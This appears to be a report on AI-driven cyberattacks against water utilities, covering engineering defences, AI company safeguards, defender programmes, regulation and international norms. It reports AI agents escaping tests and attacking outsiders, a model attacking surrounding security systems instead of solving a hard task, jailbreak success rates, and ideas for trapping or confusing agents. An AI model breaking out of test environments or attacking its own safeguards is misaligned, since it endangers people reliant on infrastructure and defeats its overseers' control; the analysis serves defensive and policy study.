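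| Physical limits | Lasting damage from harmful commands | Often cheap parts, plus an engineer's time |
| Manual fallback and rehearsed recovery | Loss of service once the computers fail | Enough trained people |

### Keeping intruders away from the controls

The August 2026 advice from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA begins with an inventory. An out-of-date inventory is more dangerous when attackers can easily automate their searches. Virginia Wright, who manages a security programme at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, warns that attackers' tools are "always on, always seeking out vulnerable entry points". If staff check their records once a year, an attacker may find a contractor's new modem months before they do.

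Taking equipment off the public internet would probably have prevented many of the July 2026 attacks, which mostly hit exposed devices. It also works against AI agents, whose speed doesn't help them if they have no route to the device. But the advice can be hard to follow. Wright and Lampe (2024), in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook*, describe a fictional small utility, based on real cases, whose staff drive one to two hours to reach remote pump stations, so remote control would save them much of a working day.

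Access controls include strong passwords, a second proof of identity for remote logins, and limits on which computers may change a controller's program. Some of these remain effective against a faster attacker. A random password of twelve letters and digits has 62<sup>12</sup> possible values, so an attacker making a million guesses a second would need about 50 million years on average to find it. An agent is more likely to succeed by stealing a password or deceiving an employee, so the second proof of identity is still needed.

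Segmentation has a mixed record. A barrier stopped the attackers at Monterrey's water utility, but agents got past the one in Zero Energy, AISI's hardened test network, and reached the protected section. A one-way link is stronger because it lets data leave the control network but physically can't carry anything back. Managers can see tank levels from the office without giving an intruder there a path to the pumps. However, a one-way link can't be used for remote control, which many small utilities want most.

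Faster attacks weaken monitoring more than any other layer of defense. Staff on watch have many chances to notice an intrusion that lasts as long as a typical run on Zero Energy, but few chances if AI agents reach the control network within minutes, as they did in Booz Allen's laboratory. An alarm that sounds at 3 a.m. and goes unread until 7 gives the attacker four hours to act before anyone responds.

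### A limit that software cannot override

Cyber-informed engineering, an approach developed by Idaho National Laboratory (INL), assumes that determined attackers will get in however good the security is. *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* (Menser, 2025) explains that the aim is to build systems that suffer little damage or fail safely when that happens. Engineers decide which outcomes would be intolerable, then change the physical design to prevent or limit them. According to *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025), they don't have to become security experts because they can use engineering tools they already know.

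*A National Secure-by-Design Strategy* (Wright, Bochman and Ohrt, 2023) illustrates the approach with an imaginary utility that wants to start and stop the pumps at a remote station through a cloud service. Lampe and Wright's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (2024) present a version of the case in which the service passes the usual security checks. The supplier issues regular updates, the cloud company is experienced, and the connection is encrypted. The engineers then ask what an attacker who got past these protections could do. At worst, the attacker could use the pumps' own controls to damage them, which would put the station out of service for 18 months.

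The team's solution is a $50 time-delay relay, a non-digital switch that makes a pump wait a set time between changes of state. If the wait were ten minutes, the pump could change state at most six times an hour, however many commands it received. The relay has no software or network connection, so an intruder can't reprogram it remotely, even with a more capable AI agent.

Lampe and Gold point out that an attacker might falsify a controller's sensor readings, rewrite its program or alter the commands it sends. The relay protects the pump in each case because it comes after the controller and doesn't depend on the controller's sensor readings or program.

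Even with this $50 safeguard, an intruder could still stop the water by switching off the pumps. Staff would then have to drive to the station and run it by hand, and Lampe and Wright expect very little loss if they do. The safeguard reduces a possible 18-month outage to a problem that the utility's own operators can fix in a day.

Other physical limits work similarly. WaterISAC's *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* suggests sizing a chemical pump so that a dangerous overdose is much less likely, which would also help if a sensor failed by accident. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) recommend a pressure switch after each pump to protect the water main. Each device guards only against harms the engineers thought of, and a pump with no spare capacity may be too small when the town grows.

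Industrial plants have long used relief valves and similar devices, which is good reason to expect physical limits to work. But the utility in INL's case is fictional, and none of these works measures how much damage the approach has prevented at real utilities. The available figures cover only adoption. Idaho now gives water projects a better chance of state funding if they include cyber-informed engineering, and Menser reports that 45% of those who answered the state's call for letters of interest planned to include it, though the funding gave them an obvious incentive to say so. Andrew Ohrt, a consultant who works with INL on the approach, thinks that 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward and that small utilities will find them easier than large ones.

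### Running the plant by hand

When hackers attacked the water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, it switched to manual operation and kept supplying the city and customers in three neighbouring townships. Menser attributes this kind of recovery partly to the age of American water systems, most of which still use equipment that is easy to operate by hand. This advantage will shrink as utilities replace that equipment with networked controls.

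Skills can disappear along with the old equipment. Aspen Digital's *Cybersecurity on Tap* cites a survey in which 52% of full-time water operators planned to retire within ten years. APWA's slides call manual operation a "lost art" and describe a utility that worked out which procedures and resources it would need to run its plant without automation. Wright and colleagues recommend regular exercises in which the automation is missing or unreliable. Exercises with unreliable automation are probably harder, because staff have to realise that a normal-looking screen may be wrong.

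The number of staff limits how much of a water system a utility can run by hand. Suppose an attack stops ten pump stations, each an hour's drive from the next, at a utility with two operators. They could restart the last station after about five hours, well within the 19 hours that a full tank might last. But if someone then has to switch the pumps on and off as the tanks fill and empty, two people will not be enough for ten stations.

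The utility in INL's case has a contract that would let it staff manual operation for up to two weeks. That should be plenty for an attack on one town, but it would be far too short if a thousand utilities failed together and waited an average of 25 weeks for specialists, as in the earlier example. Neighbouring towns might also all be relying on the same contractor. A utility that keeps spare controllers and offline copies of their programs, and has practised installing them, can recover sooner and may not need to wait for specialists.

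### Defences aimed at the agent itself

Dubber and Lazar want operators to go further and keep backups that don't depend on any computer, including paper copies of critical records and manual ways of signalling. Nobody has tested these against an AI agent, but their value doesn't depend on what kind of attacker caused the failure. Many utilities got through July 2026 by working manually, as Maersk did during NotPetya. Somebody has to keep the paper records up to date, though, because a ten-year-old drawing of the pipes could mislead a repair crew.

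Dubber and Lazar's proposals for attacking the agent are much more speculative. One, for which they report no tests, is to feed it corrupted data so that it becomes less effective or behaves erratically. This might be useful on an office network, but it could be dangerous in a plant. Claude ruined Forescout's controller by accident, so an agent that defenders had deliberately confused might do more damage to the pumps than a competent one.

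They also suggest decoys that would lure an agent into copying itself onto isolated machines, where defenders could study or dismantle it. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* set off decoys, which is some evidence that decoys can help detect an agent. Trapping every copy is much harder, however, and no experiment described here has tried it. They also propose that telecommunications and cloud companies watch for agents spreading across the internet, which no experiment described here has tested either.

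Some security software learns a plant's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Dubber and Lazar want versions designed for critical infrastructure. The main difficulty is false alarms. If the software examined 5,000 events a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get about five false alarms a day, or more than 1,800 a year, compared with perhaps one real intrusion. Two operators running a town's water supply would soon stop checking the alarms. A monitoring company that sorts alarms for many utilities could make the system usable.

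### Why small utilities don't use known remedies

Most of the useful measures are old. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that security guidance has long included segmentation and non-digital backups, and attribute their limited use to cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in existing protections. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 80% of American water systems lack even basic precautions. The figure comes from a senator's press release, so it is best treated as a rough indication.

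Lack of money and staff is the most obvious obstacle. About 45,000 American water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural systems face severe funding shortages, usually employ no security experts and run ageing, insecure equipment. Hiring one specialist for $100,000 a year would cost each customer $100 a year in a system with 1,000 customers, compared with ten cents in a city with a million.

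Money alone would not solve the problem because, as Sabin notes, testing or upgrading a control system may disrupt services that must keep running. Restarting an old controller to install an update could cut off a town's water, and the attack the update guards against may never come. Postponing the update can be sensible for one plant, but thousands of such decisions leave the country with many easy targets. Physical limits and manual fallback suit these plants well because they don't require fixing the old software.

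### The 2023 memo and the plan to replace it

In a March 2023 memo, the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to states' mandatory on-site surveys of each water system, which take place at least every three to five years. CISAC's *A Cyber Threat to U.S. Drinking Water* quotes the memo's warning that many systems had neglected basic precautions and were at high risk.

Before the memo appeared, CyberSecurity Magazine (2022) reported industry complaints that these surveys were the wrong tool and that the federal government had no experts in water cybersecurity. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry associations joined them. A court suspended the memo, and the EPA withdrew it in October 2023. The memo, often called a rule, only reinterpreted existing regulations, which made it quicker to issue than a new rule and easier to challenge.

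The attack on Aliquippa came the following month, but the memo probably would not have prevented it even if it had stayed in force. Systems are surveyed every three years, so only about 22% would have been surveyed in the eight months since March. Three years is also a long time between checks when AI agents become much better at hacking within months. The memo would have been more valuable for establishing that every utility had to meet some standard.

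The EPA can still require risk assessments and emergency plans, and can order utilities to fix critical flaws in an emergency. Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky say that many small water systems fall outside the agency's authority, and that it has no clear legal power to impose broad security requirements on the rest. Some states have begun to write their own requirements.

Kramer and colleagues propose a five-part federal plan, published in October 2026. It calls for stronger defences at large water utilities, hands-on help for smaller ones and federal support for both. This division makes sense because about 450 large and 4,500 medium-sized systems serve most of the population and can employ specialists, though Kramer and colleagues say even these systems lack advanced protections that airlines and banks use. A small town would benefit more from a visiting engineer than from requirements that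 nobody there can carry out.

Senators Amy Klobuchar and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill, which has not become law, that would set tiered standards for water cybersecurity and provide $600 million a year for it. An equal split among about 50,000 community systems would give each one $12,000 a year, which is too little to hire anyone but enough to buy many relays and some outside monitoring.

### Free help for utilities

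In the meantime, utilities are relying on free programmes. The White House launched a six-month pilot, Project Watershed 250, in Texas on 31 August 2026. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing services, and that officials had been planning the pilot for months before the summer attacks. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot* (2026) says the pilot will include security assessments and hands-on repairs. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, so six months is enough time to test the method but not to reach most of them.

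Dragos, the consulting company Accenture and the training organisation SANS Institute announced a jointly funded $10 million foundation in October. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that it will give up to 500 utilities software, equipment, installation and training, with no time limit and no government involvement. If it reaches all 500, that comes to $20,000 per utility. Any American water, wastewater, electricity or gas utility with annual revenue below $100 million may apply, which the founders say covers 97% of them.

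The founders also have a commercial interest. CyberScoop reports that Accenture is buying a majority stake in Dragos for $3.25 billion, and utilities that learn to use Dragos's tools for free may later become customers or recommend them to others. The help is no less useful to a town that could never have paid for it, but this interest may lead the foundation to favour Dragos's monitoring software over a $50 relay that the company doesn't sell.

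A third effort, the Water Watch Center, began in August. The National Rural Water Association, one of the two groups that fought the 2023 memo, runs it with DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers. Geller reports that the centre pays security companies to monitor and advise rural utilities, and that it was helping utilities in 26 states by late November. But Industrial Cyber Brief put the number of small utilities seeking free monitoring at nearly 100, or about one in 450 of the systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer.

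The three programmes are only a few months old, and none has published evidence that it prevented an attack or shortened an outage. A simple test of the Texas pilot would be to repeat the EPA inspector general's outside scan of water systems before and after it, at utilities that took part and similar ones that did not. This would show whether fewer utilities had equipment exposed to the internet after the pilot. It would not show whether staff could run the pumps by hand, which utilities could find out only by switching off the automation for a day.

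## Restrictions on AI models, help for defenders and agreements between states

Unlike a small town, AI companies and governments have a say in which AI models attackers can use and how soon. They can act before an attack reaches the town's water pumps, but most of what they can do depends on somebody controlling access to the model.

### What AI companies restrict

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with attacks. Separate programs called classifiers look for misuse while the model is running, and further checks follow. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more refusals and closer monitoring.

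OpenAI tested the refusals with requests designed to get past them. Astra refused 91.5%, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but attackers can keep trying. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). As with repeated intrusions, real attempts are not fully independent, and an attacker who gets one useful answer still has much to do before completing an attack. The test also covered only the model's own refusals, not the classifiers that back them up.

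These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders can't judge how hard the test was. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that over two years AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, though doing so had come to take longer.

Safeguards also obstruct defenders, because a defender's request to find a flaw can look the same as an attacker's. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work. Identity checks are meant to reduce this. Anthropic has offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with less blocking since October 2026, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, with other defenders to follow. These checks do not address the illegal resellers that some attackers use, according to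 the NCSC.

Companies can also delay or withhold a release. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public.

A delay achieves little if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief with enough computing power can then run the model without the company's checks. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in July 2025 thought security at many AI companies was closer to that of a university or start-up than to what model weights needed. A year later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised stronger encryption and protection for weights, as well as isolated environments for testing. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new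 requirements. Outsiders can't easily tell how well these measures work, since publishing the details would help a thief.

Monitoring has to catch agents that misbehave without orders as well as people who misuse them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test in which a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on a known incident, and the next one may look different. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, in which case the failure was leaving an internal test without them.

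Open-weight models weaken all of these measures:

| Measure | What happens with an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users can retrain the model, and the developer can't repair copies they already have |
| Classifiers and monitoring | The model runs on the user's own computers, where the developer sees nothing |
| Identity checks | There is no account to check |
| Delayed release | It works until the release, which nobody can then undo |
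| Protection of weights | That model has no secret left to steal, though stronger closed models still do |

Restrictions on closed models therefore mainly give defenders more time, until open-weight models catch up. In 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber skills, and it has since found a shorter lag. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

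### Giving defenders the strongest models first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave its Mythos Preview model to eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations joined in June after meeting security requirements.

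The model was very good at finding flaws. One had survived for 27 years in an operating system with a reputation for security. Getting flaws fixed has been much slower. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, who used Anthropic's public records as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
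|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

The first figure is easy to misread because it counts candidates, which *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone has checked it. A fairer comparison is between the 217 fixes and the 5,276 remaining entries, which gives about 4%. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 fixes among the 5,087 flaws it had reported to software maintainers, or about 12%. Garrity's figures imply almost the same number of reported flaws (5,083), so the two counts differ mainly in the number of fixes. Some fixes may not have reached the public ledger. Even on Anthropic's count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws were still unfixed, and an attacker with a similar model might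 find them too.

Checking the findings takes a lot of human work. By 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate findings and had manually reviewed about 6,000 of them in six months. The total then grew by almost 9,000 in 25 days. If both totals use the same definition, candidates were arriving about ten times as fast as people had been reviewing them.

Anthropic has responded by passing some of this work on. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, and it launched a free scanning service that sends out reports without human review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were confirmed as minor ones. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of findings are genuine, but the two figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's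 rate comes from findings that reviewers assessed, and one program's reports may not be typical.

Garrity also notes that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws. This might mean that the flaws matter little, or that the defenders' head start is working.

Anthropic (2026) concedes that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough. On 8 October it announced a programme for critical infrastructure, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect power grids, water utilities and transport. The eleven founding partners include Dragos, Booz Allen and the equipment maker Rockwell Automation. Working through such companies makes sense, because a town with two water operators has nobody to run the model or check its findings, and an equipment maker can fix a flaw once for all its customers. However, Dragos and Booz Allen, which supply much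 of the evidence on AI and industrial equipment, now have a business relationship with Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Learning about another flaw is of little use to a plant that can't install the fix. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, notes that it is unclear how the partners will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. Anthropic itself says that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*).

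Anthropic has a separate programme for state, local and tribal governments. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 in credits each. If each recipient got the maximum, $15 million would cover 150 governments. The United States has about 90,000 local governments.

OpenAI's larger equivalent, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, commits $1 billion to subsidised models, training and technical support around the world. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) lists water systems, electricity providers and local governments among those eligible. If the whole sum went to America's 50,000 or so community water systems, each would get about $20,000, much of it as access to models. Glasswing's experience suggests that the number of installed fixes would be a better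 measure of success than the amount spent.

### Training agents to attack

Zhuo and colleagues think that defenders need more than access to general models. They argue that looking for flaws in code does not reveal which ones an attacker could exploit or how an attack would unfold. They propose that defenders train agents to carry out attacks, confine those agents to audited cyber ranges, and use what they learn to build separate agents that can only defend. For the same reason, security companies have long hired people to break into systems.

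There is some evidence that giving defenders access to AI models helps. Anthropic reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would have needed. Defenders who can test a plant's protections quickly can repeat the test after every change, but faster practice would help attackers too.

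In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) worry that AI agents spread hacking skill. Older hacking tools still required an operator who understood the results, whereas an agent can supply much of that understanding. They expect attackers to benefit more in the short term, although affordable testing might eventually help organisations that can't hire experts. They also warn against relying on a rule that a person must approve each step, because it can prevent accidents but won't stop a criminal from approving an attack.

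Happe and colleagues propose reviewing dangerous AI research before publication, as some institutions already do in biology. Researchers who built a model able to sabotage critical infrastructure would test it only in isolation and would not publish it. A leak would be very serious because a stolen model can be copied and run for very little money, whereas someone who steals a biological method still needs an expensive laboratory.

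The objection is strong against publishing attack agents but weaker against training them in secret. Mythos Preview became a capable hacker without specific training for it, as Happe and colleagues note, so refusing to train such agents would not stop the skill from spreading. But secret training depends on keeping the agents secret and confined, and AISI's agents acted against outsiders during cyber-range tests in July 2026.

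### American and European rules

The United States has no law that requires approval for a new AI model, but its government has intervened in releases. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

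Thirty days is enough for useful testing. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, before its release, though AISI published the results about two weeks after the release. Deciding what a government should do with such results is harder. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework in early November. Companies can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are blocking models because they are dangerous or because the officials disfavour the companies that made them.

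Three proposals in Congress would put such powers into law, though none had passed by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

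The Federation of American Scientists' experts identified a gap in incentives: a company that pays for better security gets only part of the benefit. Liability would address this gap and would apply directly to cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, agents' time horizon would grow about 14-fold in that period.

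The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The escapes of 2026 may be the first major test of these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The agents escaped during tests, which creates a legal difficulty. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act would apply to a model only once it went on sale and would not cover attacks it made during internal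 experiments.

Neither EU nor American rules deal well with open-weight models from abroad. The EU can restrict a foreign company's access to its market, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded. American rules don't bind a Chinese developer that releases its model in China.

### Norms and the laws of war

In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states use computer networks, and the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate their legal obligations and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. Under another, they should respond to requests for help when attacks on such infrastructure come from their territory.

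The first norm covers only activity that "intentionally" does damage, which leaves out an agent that attacks a water plant by mistake. It also doesn't clearly cover a state that breaks into a power grid without yet damaging anything. The norm on requests for help may be more useful against a runaway agent, because the country where the agent is running has no reason to protect it. But all the norms are voluntary, and attacks on infrastructure have continued since 2015.

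Humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, is stricter. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects drinking water supplies, dams and nuclear power stations. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but the Red Cross considers every state bound by the ban on attacking things that civilians need to survive. In 2023 the Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers, which repeat this ban and forbid malware that spreads automatically and harms civilian and military targets alike. An AI agent that copied itself indiscriminately through other people's networks would seem to violate the rule on malware. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) points out that nothing enforces the rules.

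Saito and colleagues examine the narrower problem of when a civilian who uses an AI agent loses protection from attack. Under the law, civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. To count as direct participation under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, an act must cause the harm in one step or be an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. A volunteer who uses a chatbot to write an attack program and then launches it meets this test, and so does one who approves an agent's actions one at a time.

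A volunteer who gives an agent a broad goal and walks away is harder to classify, because the agent chooses the targets and steps later and the law has no other person's conduct to assess. Saito and colleagues conclude that the guidance would treat this volunteer like a weapons manufacturer, who contributes only indirectly. Someone who lays a mine does count as taking part, because they decided in advance how it would act. Saito and colleagues therefore want developers to record how much the user decided at the outset, which existing AI rules don't require.

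This argument is persuasive when the user gives the agent a vague goal, but less so when the user names a particular water plant, because that is much closer to laying a mine. It also concerns only whether soldiers may attack the volunteer. Cutting off civilians' water would remain unlawful whether a person or an agent chose the steps.

### Limiting spread, checking promises and finding the culprit

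Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban on military cyber agents would work and would rather limit how far the agents spread. Under their approach, governments would keep the agents from proxy groups and avoid operations that might leak them. Researchers would weigh the risks before releasing weights or training code, and might share some work only with trusted colleagues. They believe somebody could rebuild an agent from its model weights alone, so even a partial leak would be dangerous.

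The main advantage of this approach is that a state can secure its own cyberweapons without a rival's agreement. It benefits even if no other state does the same, because stolen tools can be used against their makers. The weakness is that commercial and open-weight models can now do much of what a military agent would, so keeping military software secret doesn't contain those capabilities.

Export rules have also had trouble limiting the spread of hacking software. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries coordinate controls on weapons and sensitive technology, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. Happe and colleagues describe how researchers and companies objected that the wording would hinder people who share information about software flaws across borders to fix them. The United States declined to implement the rule as written, and the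 members later narrowed it. Any rule on attack agents would face the same difficulty, since defenders also want to use them.

Any agreement about who may have AI agents capable of cyberattacks would be hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can look for large plants and measure radioactive material, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy in secret and run cheaply. Inspectors might detect the training of a very large model, because it needs a large data centre, but they could not tell from the building whether its owner later used the model to attack.

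A promise not to attack certain targets is easier to check, because the victim usually notices an attack. Investigators must then establish who was responsible, which was still uncertain weeks after the July 2026 water attacks. AI agents could make this harder. Happe and colleagues note that an agent's choices are difficult to explain even afterwards. Attackers who all use the same open-weight model would also leave fewer distinctive habits for investigators to recognise. If each accusation had a 90% chance of being right, ten independent accusations would include at least one mistake about 65% of the time.

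Governments could reduce the danger of such mistakes by talking to each other. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that, after a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. At another meeting in November, President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. These talks go beyond the earlier pledge on nuclear decisions and fit the Federation of American Scientists' advice to focus on loss of control and attacks on infrastructure.

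A government could use an incident channel to warn a rival that an agent had escaped and was not acting on orders. The rival might not believe the warning, because a state that had ordered the attack would have good reason to send the same message. The government would also have to know about the escape in time. A delay like OpenAI's in the Hugging Face case would be far too long in a military crisis.

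A government warning a suspicious rival about an AI-driven cyberattack could use AI companies' records as evidence. Anthropic traced the 2025 espionage campaign through the attackers' accounts. If AI companies kept secure logs of what their agents did and could search them within hours, the government could show the rival the relevant records, unless the agent ran on an open-weight model.
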